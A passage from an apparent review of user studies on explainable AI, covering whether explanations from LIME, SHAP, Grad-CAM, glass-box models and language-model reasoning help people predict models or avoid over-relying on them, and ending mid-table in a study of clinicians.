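No explanation reliably helped people predict the model's answers, not even the linear model's own weights, which describe it completely and exactly. A review contains too many words for anyone to add up their weights mentally, so even a glass-box model can be too large for people to simulate. Arora and colleagues cite a study of property prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

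Editing requires less knowledge of the model, because knowing a few influential words is enough to lower its confidence. Cue words clearly helped here, by an estimated 14.3 points after the researchers adjusted for which reviews people saw (95 per cent confidence interval 8.7 to 19.9). The other gains are less certain, because their intervals include zero. The estimates were 2.9 points (−0.2 to 6.0) for the linear model's weights and 5.0 points (−0.7 to 10.7) for the student without cue words.

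Participants could lower a model's confidence more while the highlights were on the screen. During training, the linear model's weights helped them lower its confidence by 21.3 points, compared with 8.0 without an explanation. Integrated gradients helped them lower BERT's confidence by 16.5 points, compared with 10.7 without an explanation, but almost none of this advantage remained in the test. LIME did not help even during training, although participants followed it. Two thirds of the time, the first word they replaced in a review was among the fifth that LIME had marked as most important. Those edits had less effect on BERT than edits guided by integrated gradients or the student.

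### Why an inexact student model helped

People learned more about changing BERT's answers from the student than from the two methods that explained BERT one review at a time. The test used BERT's own confidence, so they must have learned words that affect BERT and not just the student. Rudin's argument implies that the student should instead be a poor explanation, because it is a separate model that disagrees with BERT on about one review in eight, and readers aren't told which ones.

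The most likely reason is that the student model's weights stay the same from one review to the next, while a LIME weight may not hold beyond the review it came from. The student model is somewhat less accurate on each review, but it provides a rule people can remember and reuse. About one in five of the words participants added or deleted came from the list of cue words, even in the test.

The cue-word group may have benefited more from having a list of words than from the use of a student model to produce it. A list compiled by averaging LIME or integrated gradients over many reviews might have worked as well, but nobody received one. People who studied the linear model received no list either, so the cue-word group's 23.6 points do not mean that BERT was easier to understand than the linear model.

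A linear student is also useful only when the network behaves much like a linear model. BERT was just two points more accurate than the linear model on these reviews, and the student could reproduce most of BERT's answers from single words. The method would be much less promising for photographs of birds, where GAMs perform far worse than deep networks. Even for text, a student that matches the network on hotel reviews might not match it on a task that depends on word order, such as deciding who did what to whom.

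Skilful editing does not require much understanding either. Someone who has memorized a few cue words can push BERT's confidence up or down without knowing how it will classify a whole review. The cue-word group was best at editing, but it guessed BERT's answers no better than the group without explanations.

### Whether glass-box models are easier to understand on tables

The benefits of glass-box models are worth checking on tabular data before asking whether they carry over to deep networks. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell and colleagues, 2022) questioned those benefits for public policy. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers that tested explanations on people, summarizes the results. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people understood glass-box and black-box models when tested, and people did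 not feel that they understood the glass-box models better either. On an education task, people who received SHAP scores understood the black box less well.

The survey also describes an experiment by Cheng and colleagues with the opposite result. People scored better on tests of understanding when they were shown how a model worked, though they did not feel that they understood it better. Letting them try out different inputs also helped. The two findings are compatible because some glass-box models, such as short decision trees, are easy to follow in one's head, while others, such as a linear model with 40 columns, are too large.

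Hase and Bansal ran one of the few experiments that compared tables with text. According to Rong and colleagues, only LIME improved people's understanding among the several kinds of explanation that Hase and Bansal tested, and it helped with tables but not with text. The cue-word result suggests a reason the benefit did not carry over. A table has the same few columns in every row, so what people learn about a column applies to the next case, but the next document may contain almost none of the words that LIME highlighted in the last one.

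A more recent experiment used tabular data but explained neural networks. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, trained small networks to predict the quality of wines and whether mushrooms were edible, using six features for each. They then explained each network with a student model. One group saw a linear model ("weights"), another a decision tree two or three levels deep ("rules"), and a third a mixture of both. The 340 participants predicted the network's answer in 40 cases, with the explanation visible in some and hidden in others, and learned the true answer each time. In another 40 cases, they tried to change the network's answer by adjusting one feature.

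| Task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, predict the answer with the explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms, predict the answer with the explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Wine, change the answer | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Neither kind of explanation was better overall. Rules helped most while people could see them. On both datasets, accuracy in the rules group fell to 63.9 per cent when the tree was hidden, from 74.8 per cent for wine and 78.7 per cent for mushrooms. In the weights group, hiding the explanation made no significant difference. People apparently find it easier to remember that alcohol matters a lot than to remember a series of exact thresholds. Rules also suited the mushroom data better, because its features had a less linear effect on the answer.

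The researchers had chosen cases in which each student agreed with the network 90 per cent of the time. Someone who followed the visible tree perfectly would have scored 90 per cent, but participants scored at most 78.7 per cent, even though the tree was tiny. These participants had also passed a simple test of whether they understood the display, which another 300 people had failed. Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much people would have learned from the network's answers alone.

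To explain these results, Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer model of how people reason, which includes several strategies that people had described in interviews. In simulated trials on the wine data, approximating the linear model's arithmetic predicted the network's output correctly only 48.1 per cent of the time, while going by the general influence of each feature was right 73.3 per cent of the time. Arithmetic worked better on the mushroom data, where the numbers were smaller. Although these figures are simulated, CoXAM's accuracy closely matched the participants' across conditions. The results suggest that people can understand an additive model fairly well without doing the addition that makes it exact.

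### Judging birds from heat maps and prototypes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations of image models in 19 experiments with 50 people each. It mainly used photographs of birds and hid the species names so that participants would have to rely on the explanations.

The study tested one post-hoc method, Grad-CAM, and three networks designed to be readable. ProtoPNet matches parts of the picture to stored patches of training pictures. ProtoTree arranges such patches in a decision tree, where each step depends on whether the picture contains something like that step's patch. BagNet is the closest of the four to an additive model. For each species, it scores many small regions of the picture and adds up the scores, then it chooses the species with the highest total. Its heat map shows the regions' scores, although a deep network still produces each score.

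In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and decided whether the prediction was right. In a harder task, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The last column of the table covers pictures that the network classified correctly.

| Method | Right predictions that people accepted | Wrong predictions that people accepted | Correct species picked from four |
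|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one has already been told. But they did not test anyone without an explanation, because people shown a bird photograph with no species name would have had nothing to judge. The experiments therefore show that the explanations did not help people reliably reject wrong predictions, but they do not show that explanations made people more trusting.

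When the network was wrong, participants also struggled to find the correct species among the four. They chose correctly 26.4 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM, which is no better than guessing, and 32.0 per cent with BagNet. Explanations that help people only when the model is right are of little use for catching its mistakes.

The BagNet result matters most for the comparison with additive models. Kim and colleagues also asked people which species the network had chosen. For BagNet, the answer was the species whose heat map had the most red and the least blue. Participants got this right for 50.4 per cent of the pictures that the network had classified correctly and 30.0 per cent of those it had got wrong, compared with 69.2 and 53.6 per cent for Grad-CAM. The map with the exact scores was harder to use than the post-hoc one, probably because BagNet's maps for the most likely species looked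 nearly alike. A GAM's graph avoids this problem because it has numbers on an axis, whereas nobody can add up hundreds of shades of red by eye. As in the comparison between a GAM and SHAP, however, the two methods explained different networks, which may account for some of the gap.

Participants struggled to follow ProtoTree's decisions, even though the model is designed to be readable. The full tree had 511 decision points, which overwhelmed people in trials, so participants only had to make the last two decisions. They picked the right species only 33.8 per cent of the time, although they scored 86.5 per cent on questions about a simple decision tree. They could not judge whether a patch was "present" by the network's criteria. Their ratings of how similar two patches looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores, and ProtoPNet's scores showed no significant relationship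 with people's ratings either.

Other researchers object to parts of this design. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that people cannot rate vague qualities reliably on a fine scale, and that the experiments hid the strength of each match, which prototype networks use to reach an answer. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) argues that simplifying the more complicated explanations makes the comparison unfair, because complexity is one of their faults. Showing the match scores might have helped people with ProtoPNet, but showing the whole tree would almost certainly have made ProtoTree's results worse.

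Participants still valued explanations. On average, they wanted an unexplained model to be 6.2 per cent more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 per cent more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and lowered this to 3.5 once they saw their scores. Rong and colleagues report a similar effect from a study by Chromik and colleagues, in which people became less sure that they understood a model after they had to apply what they knew.

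### Learning to predict an image classifier

Colin and colleagues tested whether people can learn a rule from heat maps and apply it to new images. They recruited 1,150 people for three tasks, each with two classes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw any during the test, so participants could not read the answer directly from a map.

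One comparison group saw no heat maps. Another saw maps of whatever stands out visually in a picture, made by a program that did not use the classifier. This second group was there to show whether a colourful map helps just by making people pay more attention.

For the first task, the researchers trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves using pictures that led it to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. The second task used leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third used a standard image classifier and two kinds of fox that it often confused. The researchers chose the pictures for the first and third tasks so that the classifier was wrong half the time, so recognizing the animal did not help people predict the classifier's answer. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

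| Heat map while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy on the huskies and wolves by about 21 points, much more than any explanation did when people guessed answers about hotel reviews. So post-hoc explanations of a deep image network can help people understand it. The unrelated maps did not help, so the benefit came from what the real maps showed. On the leaves, the gains were at most about half as large, and the ranking of the methods changed. The plain gradient was among the best methods on the leaves, though it had been among the weakest on the huskies and wolves. No method helped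 significantly on the foxes.

The husky classifier's rule was short and visible. Once a map showed that the network used the snow, a person could apply that rule to every new picture, as with the cue words in the reviews. The fox task had no such rule. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed there because they show which part of an image a network uses but not what it detects in that part.

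To test this idea, they measured how alike the marked regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike. The evidence is suggestive but comes from six methods and only three tasks, and the foxes differed from the other pictures in other ways. For example, the classifier had learned the foxes along with many other classes, and may not have followed any simple rule.

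The researchers also checked whether faithful maps were more useful. They scored each method with a common automatic test, which deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's confidence falls. Methods that did well on this test were no more helpful to people, and if anything slightly less so. Faithfulness may still matter, because the maps unrelated to the classifier helped nobody, and the deletion test is doubtful because it relies on damaged pictures. Kim and colleagues found similarly that a different automatic score, which measures how closely a heat map matches the position of the object, had almost no connection with how confident people were in the prediction.

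### Looking for faulty models

People may need to understand a network mainly to tell whether something is wrong with it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a heat map from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

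Some of the models were sound, and others had one of four faults. The researchers had trained one model on pictures whose backgrounds revealed the breed, and another on wrong labels. They had replaced some of a third model's weights with random numbers, and they tested the fourth on breeds it had not been trained on.

People gave the sound model a median rating of 4 with plain gradients or SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. They clearly rejected the model with wrong labels, rating it 1 or 2, and also rejected the model with random weights and the one tested on unknown breeds. But they overwhelmingly cited the predicted breeds as their reason, and rarely the heat maps, and anyone who knows dogs could have seen without an explanation that those predictions were wrong.

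The model that relied on backgrounds was the best test of the maps because it was the only one whose fault people could not detect from the predicted breeds. In separate tests on a network that told birds from dogs, Adebayo and colleagues had confirmed that such maps highlight a misleading background. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. Even so, their median ratings were 2 or 3, and some people still recommended the model. Unlike most of the data scientists who saw the false ages of 38, these participants noticed that something was wrong, but they were unsure what it meant.

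This result is more favourable to heat maps than the later one by Adebayo and colleagues on text tags and blurred backgrounds. In this experiment, the fault filled a large part of every picture, and the map highlighted it. The experiment was also small, and every participant saw a heat map, so it does not show how people would have rated the same models without one.

Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relied on the predicted breeds only because dogs are familiar, and that people might use the maps more on a task they know nothing about. The bird experiments come close to testing this, because people had no species names or expertise and so had little to rely on except the explanations. They still accepted most of the wrong predictions.

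## Experiments on over-reliance, from tables to written explanations

Experiments on over-reliance usually add what the bird experiments lacked, a second group that gets the same advice without an explanation.

### How researchers measure over-reliance

Researchers usually measure over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. In the example given in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), someone who agrees with a model 80 per cent of the time when it is wrong has an over-reliance of 80 per cent. An explanation increases over-reliance if this share is higher among people who see it than among people who see only the recommendation. Researchers also have to check how often people accept correct recommendations, because an explanation that made people reject everything would reduce over-reliance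 to zero.

The simple share includes people who would have made the same mistake without the model. Suppose 100 people get a wrong recommendation, and 60 of them had already chosen that answer. If 10 of the other 40 had the right answer and give it up, 70 people end up agreeing with the model, but it misled only 10. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out measures that avoid this by asking for an answer before the advice and another after it. Two of them are:

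reliance on correct advice = wrong first answers corrected after correct advice / all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

If all the other 40 people were right at first, self-reliance is 30/40, or 75 per cent. In an experiment with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that explanations improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the model's predictions easier to understand.

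Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging people's reliance by outcomes. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and a model 99.999 per cent, an unsure person should follow the model, even on the rare occasions when it turns out to be wrong. They would call reliance appropriate when people follow whichever they can expect to do better, themselves or the model. The objection matters less when researchers compare two groups that get identical advice. If an explanation leads one group to follow more wrong advice and no more right advice, that group is worse off on either definition.

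Trust questionnaires cannot replace these measures, because someone can distrust a model and still accept its answer when they have no better one.

### Apartment prices with the model visible or hidden

When Kaur and colleagues compared a GAM with SHAP, their two groups saw different models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving everybody the same predictions and changing only how they presented the model. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some people saw the model's weights, and others saw only its prediction.

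In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its estimates, but on ordinary apartments they followed their model no more closely than people given the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model's estimates were better than their own.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was much too high. Participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this estimate than those who could not. A second experiment, with new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. The glass-box model increased over-reliance even though its weights showed the flaw that participants needed to notice.

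Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers may have distracted people from the odd floor plan. They also suggest that seeing the weights may have fixed an inflated price in people's minds, because people guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who could see the weights guessed it well.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and the harm from visible weights disappeared. The fourth dropped the guessing step and showed some participants a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no message, but the difference was not significant when the message was shown. This fits the idea that the weights had distracted people, since the effect appeared even when nobody had to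 guess the model's prediction. But the message also told people to take the unusual layout into account, so it did more than free up their attention.

The third experiment raises a problem for the better measures of reliance, which ask people for an answer before showing them the model's advice. This separates the model's influence from mistakes people would have made alone, but it may also make them look at the case more carefully. Studies that use this method could therefore understate over-reliance in ordinary use, where the advice is often on the screen from the start.

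The first experiment also shows how questionnaires can mislead about reliance. People were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but their own estimates were equally far from the model's in both cases. A researcher with only the ratings would have concluded that people relied more on the visible model.

The harm appeared on a few unusual apartments, and the participants were members of the public paid a flat fee, so the results do not show that visible weights generally make decisions worse. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model did better than people without one. In the first two experiments, users of the eight-feature model with visible weights were worse at guessing its predictions than users of the other versions, and made larger errors in their own estimates.

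### The same model written in two ways

Other researchers have since used different methods and also found over-reliance on glass-box models. In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) compared decisions made with a black box and with an interpretable model. They controlled for people's prior beliefs and measured their reliance against what would have been reasonable given the information they had. They found that interpretable models could lead to over-reliance, and that the amount varied between models that researchers would consider equally interpretable.

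Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman then looked at presentation alone. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, they wrote one model both as logical rules and as a points score. To take an invented example, the rules might approve a loan if the applicant has a steady job and savings, a steady job and no debts, or savings and no debts. A score that gives one point for each of the three and requires at least two points would approve the same people.

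People relied more on the points score, and their errors were more serious. When the researchers replaced its whole numbers with awkward ones, people behaved much as they did with the rules. In the loan example, the points might become 1.3, 1.1 and 1.2, with a threshold of 2.2, which still approves the same applicants. Both forms are complete and exact, so faithfulness cannot explain the difference. Most likely, people found the simple score easy to apply and took that ease as a reason to follow it.

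If people behave differently when the same small model is written in two different ways, then glass-box models have no single effect on reliance to compare with the effect of a heat map. This makes it harder to apply results from glass-box models to deep networks.

### Language-model answers, explanations and sources

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reported a widely cited early result for text. Many earlier studies had used a model far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people defer to it would raise their scores. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, including judging whether a review was positive and answering logic questions. People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely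 to accept the model's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations are now often supporting details that a language model adds to its answer, which may or may not describe how it reached that answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such explanations with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers used commercial language models to prepare responses, which they showed to participants as the output of an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, and others with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

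| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones.

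The first row shows why a comparison group is necessary. Without any explanation, people accepted 78.2 per cent of the wrong answers, a higher share than of the right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer correctly, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible. Much of the agreement in the right-hand column therefore comes from people's own misconceptions.

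Over-reliance is also only part of an explanation's effect. Averaged over the model's right and wrong answers, people were correct 44.5 per cent of the time with the answer alone and 47.7 per cent with an explanation, because explanations helped more when the model was right than they hurt when it was wrong. With sources alone, people were correct 52.6 per cent of the time. Explanations would look better still if the model were usually right, but people would then also do well by simply accepting its answers.

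Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half, but the answer was that Brazil had more than two thirds. People still agreed with 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers whose explanations were inconsistent, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanations were consistent. The researchers did not introduce these contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

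Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked got the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't click, and 19.5 per cent when there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people clicked. Although the sources were generally accurate, 63 per cent of those who opened one still agreed with the wrong answer.

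### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in a model's reasoning about moral questions by leaving out an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short text, the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its step-by-step reasoning, which was either sound or had one of these errors. People then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

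| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People missed most of the omissions, and agreement barely fell when a step was missing. This matters because omissions were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models. Language models given the same task also caught omissions much less reliably than contradictions and inventions, which they caught well.

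The researchers also rewrote the reasoning in a hedged, neutral or confident tone, using phrases such as "definitely" or "without doubt" in the confident version. Compared with the neutral tone, the confident one cut the odds that people would report an error by about two fifths, but it barely changed agreement or trust. A trust questionnaire would therefore not have shown that people examined the confident reasoning less closely.

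The study cannot show whether reasoning increases over-reliance, because every verdict came with reasoning. Moral questions also have no agreed answer, so accepting a verdict is not clearly a mistake. Participants may have been more alert than ordinary readers, since the researchers' first question was whether there was an error.

### SHAP scores turned into prose

Some developers now use a language model to turn SHAP scores into a few readable sentences. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this on forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use made by XGBoost, an ensemble of boosted trees. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations, which had scored highly for clarity and plausibility in earlier work.

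The same two language models were the judges, and no people took part. The results show how language models respond to explanations, and at most hint at how human readers would.

In one task, the judges estimated how large the forecast's error was. All of them saw the features, the SHAP scores and the model's accuracy figures. Some also saw the written explanation for that week, while others saw a placebo, an explanation written about a different week.

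| Prose | Correct judgments | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| About this week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| About another week (placebo) | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of prose reliably improved accuracy. The researchers conclude that the mere presence of text raised confidence, since the placebo raised it nearly as much as the real explanations did. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The placebo's effect was borderline (p = 0.051), and failing to find a difference between the two kinds of prose does not show that they have the same effect. In a separate run of the task, adding prose to the scores and accuracy figures did not significantly raise confidence.

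The stronger result came from a task in which the researchers corrupted some of the inputs so that consumption in the preceding weeks looked low in winter and high in summer. The judges had to say whether each forecast was reliable. They identified 30 per cent of the corrupted cases as unreliable without prose, but only 15 per cent with it. Prose also reduced false alarms on normal weeks from 5 per cent to 1.7 per cent. It had made the judges more likely to call any forecast reliable, much as explanations made people more likely to accept any answer from Theta.

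These explanations were faithful in that they correctly reported which features had driven the forecast, but the features were false, and nothing in the prose indicated this. The data scientists who accepted a spike at age 38 had made a similar mistake with charts.

### Irrelevant detail and biased models

An explanation can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, borrow the term "trust junk" for material that makes a model look trustworthy without helping anyone assess it. They built a deliberately discriminatory model which predicted that, among law graduates, every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, the model was right 93.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a rule that predicts a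 pass for everyone (94.8 per cent).

The 83 participants judged eight candidates each and saw the model's prediction for each one. One group also saw each candidate's profile and a note on where the model came from. A second group saw accuracy figures as well. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other attributes, and short profiles of similar candidates. None of it revealed that the model used only race and sex.

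People in the third group followed 89.3 per cent of the model's errors, compared with 75.3 per cent in the other two groups. They also reported more trust than the group with the least detail, where 12 of 28 people remarked on a problem with race or sex in the predictions, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out exactly what the model was doing.

The groups were small, and the difference appeared only when participants saw all the items, so the study cannot show which items caused the harm. The study also left out a list of SHAP scores and the model's two-part rule, either of which would have exposed the discrimination immediately.

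Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, examined explanations that do show the features that matter. In studies with 818 non-experts, they compared displays from tools such as LIME and SHAP for models that decided on loans. People trusted biased models more when they understood them less, mainly because clearer displays made them more aware of the bias, which lowered their trust. Making the model fairer raised trust, but so did changing the display so that people noticed less of the bias.

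This result is more encouraging for explanations than the bar exam result because understanding moved trust in the right direction. But the researchers measured trust with ratings, so it is unclear whether people who noticed the bias would have rejected more of the model's decisions. Together, the two studies suggest that the amount of explanation matters less than whether it contains the facts that count against the model. A developer who wants approval has an incentive to leave those facts out, and people can also design explanations to mislead.

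### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that explanations should reduce over-reliance when they make checking advice much less work than doing the task. Someone who receives advice can accept it, check it or do the task alone, and people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will accept the answer unchecked.

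They tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. The mazes were 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in the large mazes, where finding the exit unaided was hard, but not measurably in the small and medium ones. A written path ("left, up, right" and so on) contained the same information but was tedious to follow, and did no better than the suggestion alone in mazes of any size. In a small exploratory test, the highlight turned blue once the path crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. In another experiment, people over-relied less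 when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

Explanations therefore do not inevitably lead to over-reliance. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because the path proves the answer regardless of how the AI found it. Fok and Weld accordingly argue that the value of an explanation for a single decision depends on whether it lets a person verify the answer, and that its faithfulness is largely irrelevant. They compare a maze to hard computational problems whose solutions take very long to find but little time to check.

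Fok and Weld also applied the idea to earlier experiments. They listed 29 combinations of study and task, and recorded whether people with the model did better than both people alone and the model alone. In five, they judged that the explanation allowed people to check the answer. People with the model outperformed both in all five, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people given only the model's answer and confidence also outperformed both, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

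The agreement is striking but not fully independent, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were public. Their list also tallies studies without pooling their effects, and its outcome is joint accuracy, which is not the same as over-reliance. Later experiments are a fairer test.

Kim and colleagues' results mostly fit the idea that over-reliance falls when people can check the answer. Sources gave people a way to check Theta's answer, and over-reliance fell. An explanation alone usually didn't, and over-reliance rose, except when the explanation contradicted itself. The results for planted errors also fit. A reader can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but to notice a missing step, the reader has to work out what should have been there.

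The account explains harm less well. Visible weights, padded displays and Theta's explanations all made people accept more wrong answers. Adding an explanation to sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent, although the links were as easy to open as before. Under this account, people should ignore an explanation that doesn't help them check the answer and behave like the group that had the advice alone, as they did with the written paths through the mazes. The harmful explanations must have persuaded or distracted people in some way, which a theory about the effort of checking doesn't cover.

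Vasconcelos and colleagues predict that explanations that are easier to understand will reduce over-reliance. But when one model was presented in two forms, the points score, presumably the easier form, led to more reliance and worse mistakes. The prediction can still hold if it is limited to explanations that make it easy to see whether an answer is right, as a highlighted path does. A simple score instead makes it easy to see how the model reached its answer, which should not be expected to reduce over-reliance.

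### What this predicts for images and text

On this account, richer data matters when it lets people check the answer against something in front of them. Many models built on tables forecast outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will default. No explanation lets people verify a forecast when it is made, and the outcome may depend partly on chance. People can spot a bad rule in a glass-box model, but they cannot use the model to confirm a particular prediction. The poor record of explanations for tables may therefore be due more to the tasks than to the explanations.

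Fok and Weld's list is consistent with this. Of the five successes, one was the maze study, four involved answering questions in words, and none involved a table. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia answers the question. Highlighting works much less well for judging whether a film review is positive, because the highlighted words may all be complimentary while the reviewer's conclusion, a few lines later, is damning. Both explanations are highlighted text, so neither the kind of data nor the style of explanation determines whether an explanation helps.

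Explanations of image models also vary in how much they help people check an answer. A photograph often contains the answer, so a map that points to a small object a viewer had overlooked could make checking quick. In the bird experiments, by contrast, people without expertise could not identify the species from a highlighted patch on a wing. Similarly, a clinician can look at the marked area of a medical image but may still be unable to confirm the diagnosis from it. Fok and Weld add that a model can be right for the wrong reason, so a viewer who sees the map highlight something irrelevant still has to work out the answer from scratch.

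Checking also takes knowledge, which may be why experts handled written explanations better in a recent competition. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded how 23 experienced trivia players used answers from language-model teammates. Teams gave their own answer, saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. The researchers measured over-reliance at 1.7 per cent and under-reliance, the failure to take up a correct AI answer, at 3.9 per cent. Players dropped a wrong answer 12 per cent more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question.

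This fits the verification account, since a player can compare a cited clue with the question. But each AI system wrote its own explanations, and those that cited clues may have been better in other respects. When one of the two AI teammates repeated a player's own wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5 per cent, and no explanation removed this weakness.

The least encouraging result for written reasoning comes from the path described in words. The description was complete and correct whenever the suggested exit was correct, but it did not help because following it took too much effort. A language model's reasoning can have many more steps, with gaps that most readers miss. By this account, a short quotation or a calculation that the reader can redo should reduce over-reliance more than a full record of the reasoning, even if the full record is more faithful to the model.

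## Studies of clinicians and patients using explained image models

Doctors know enough to check a model's answer at least partly against a patient's X-ray or skin. If explanations reduce over-reliance when they make answers easier to check, doctors should benefit more than the non-experts in most of the experiments described so far.

### Hospital cases and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran the first large test, with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 US states. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases without help and six with a model's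 predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations as heat maps over the X-ray.

Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with each model, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
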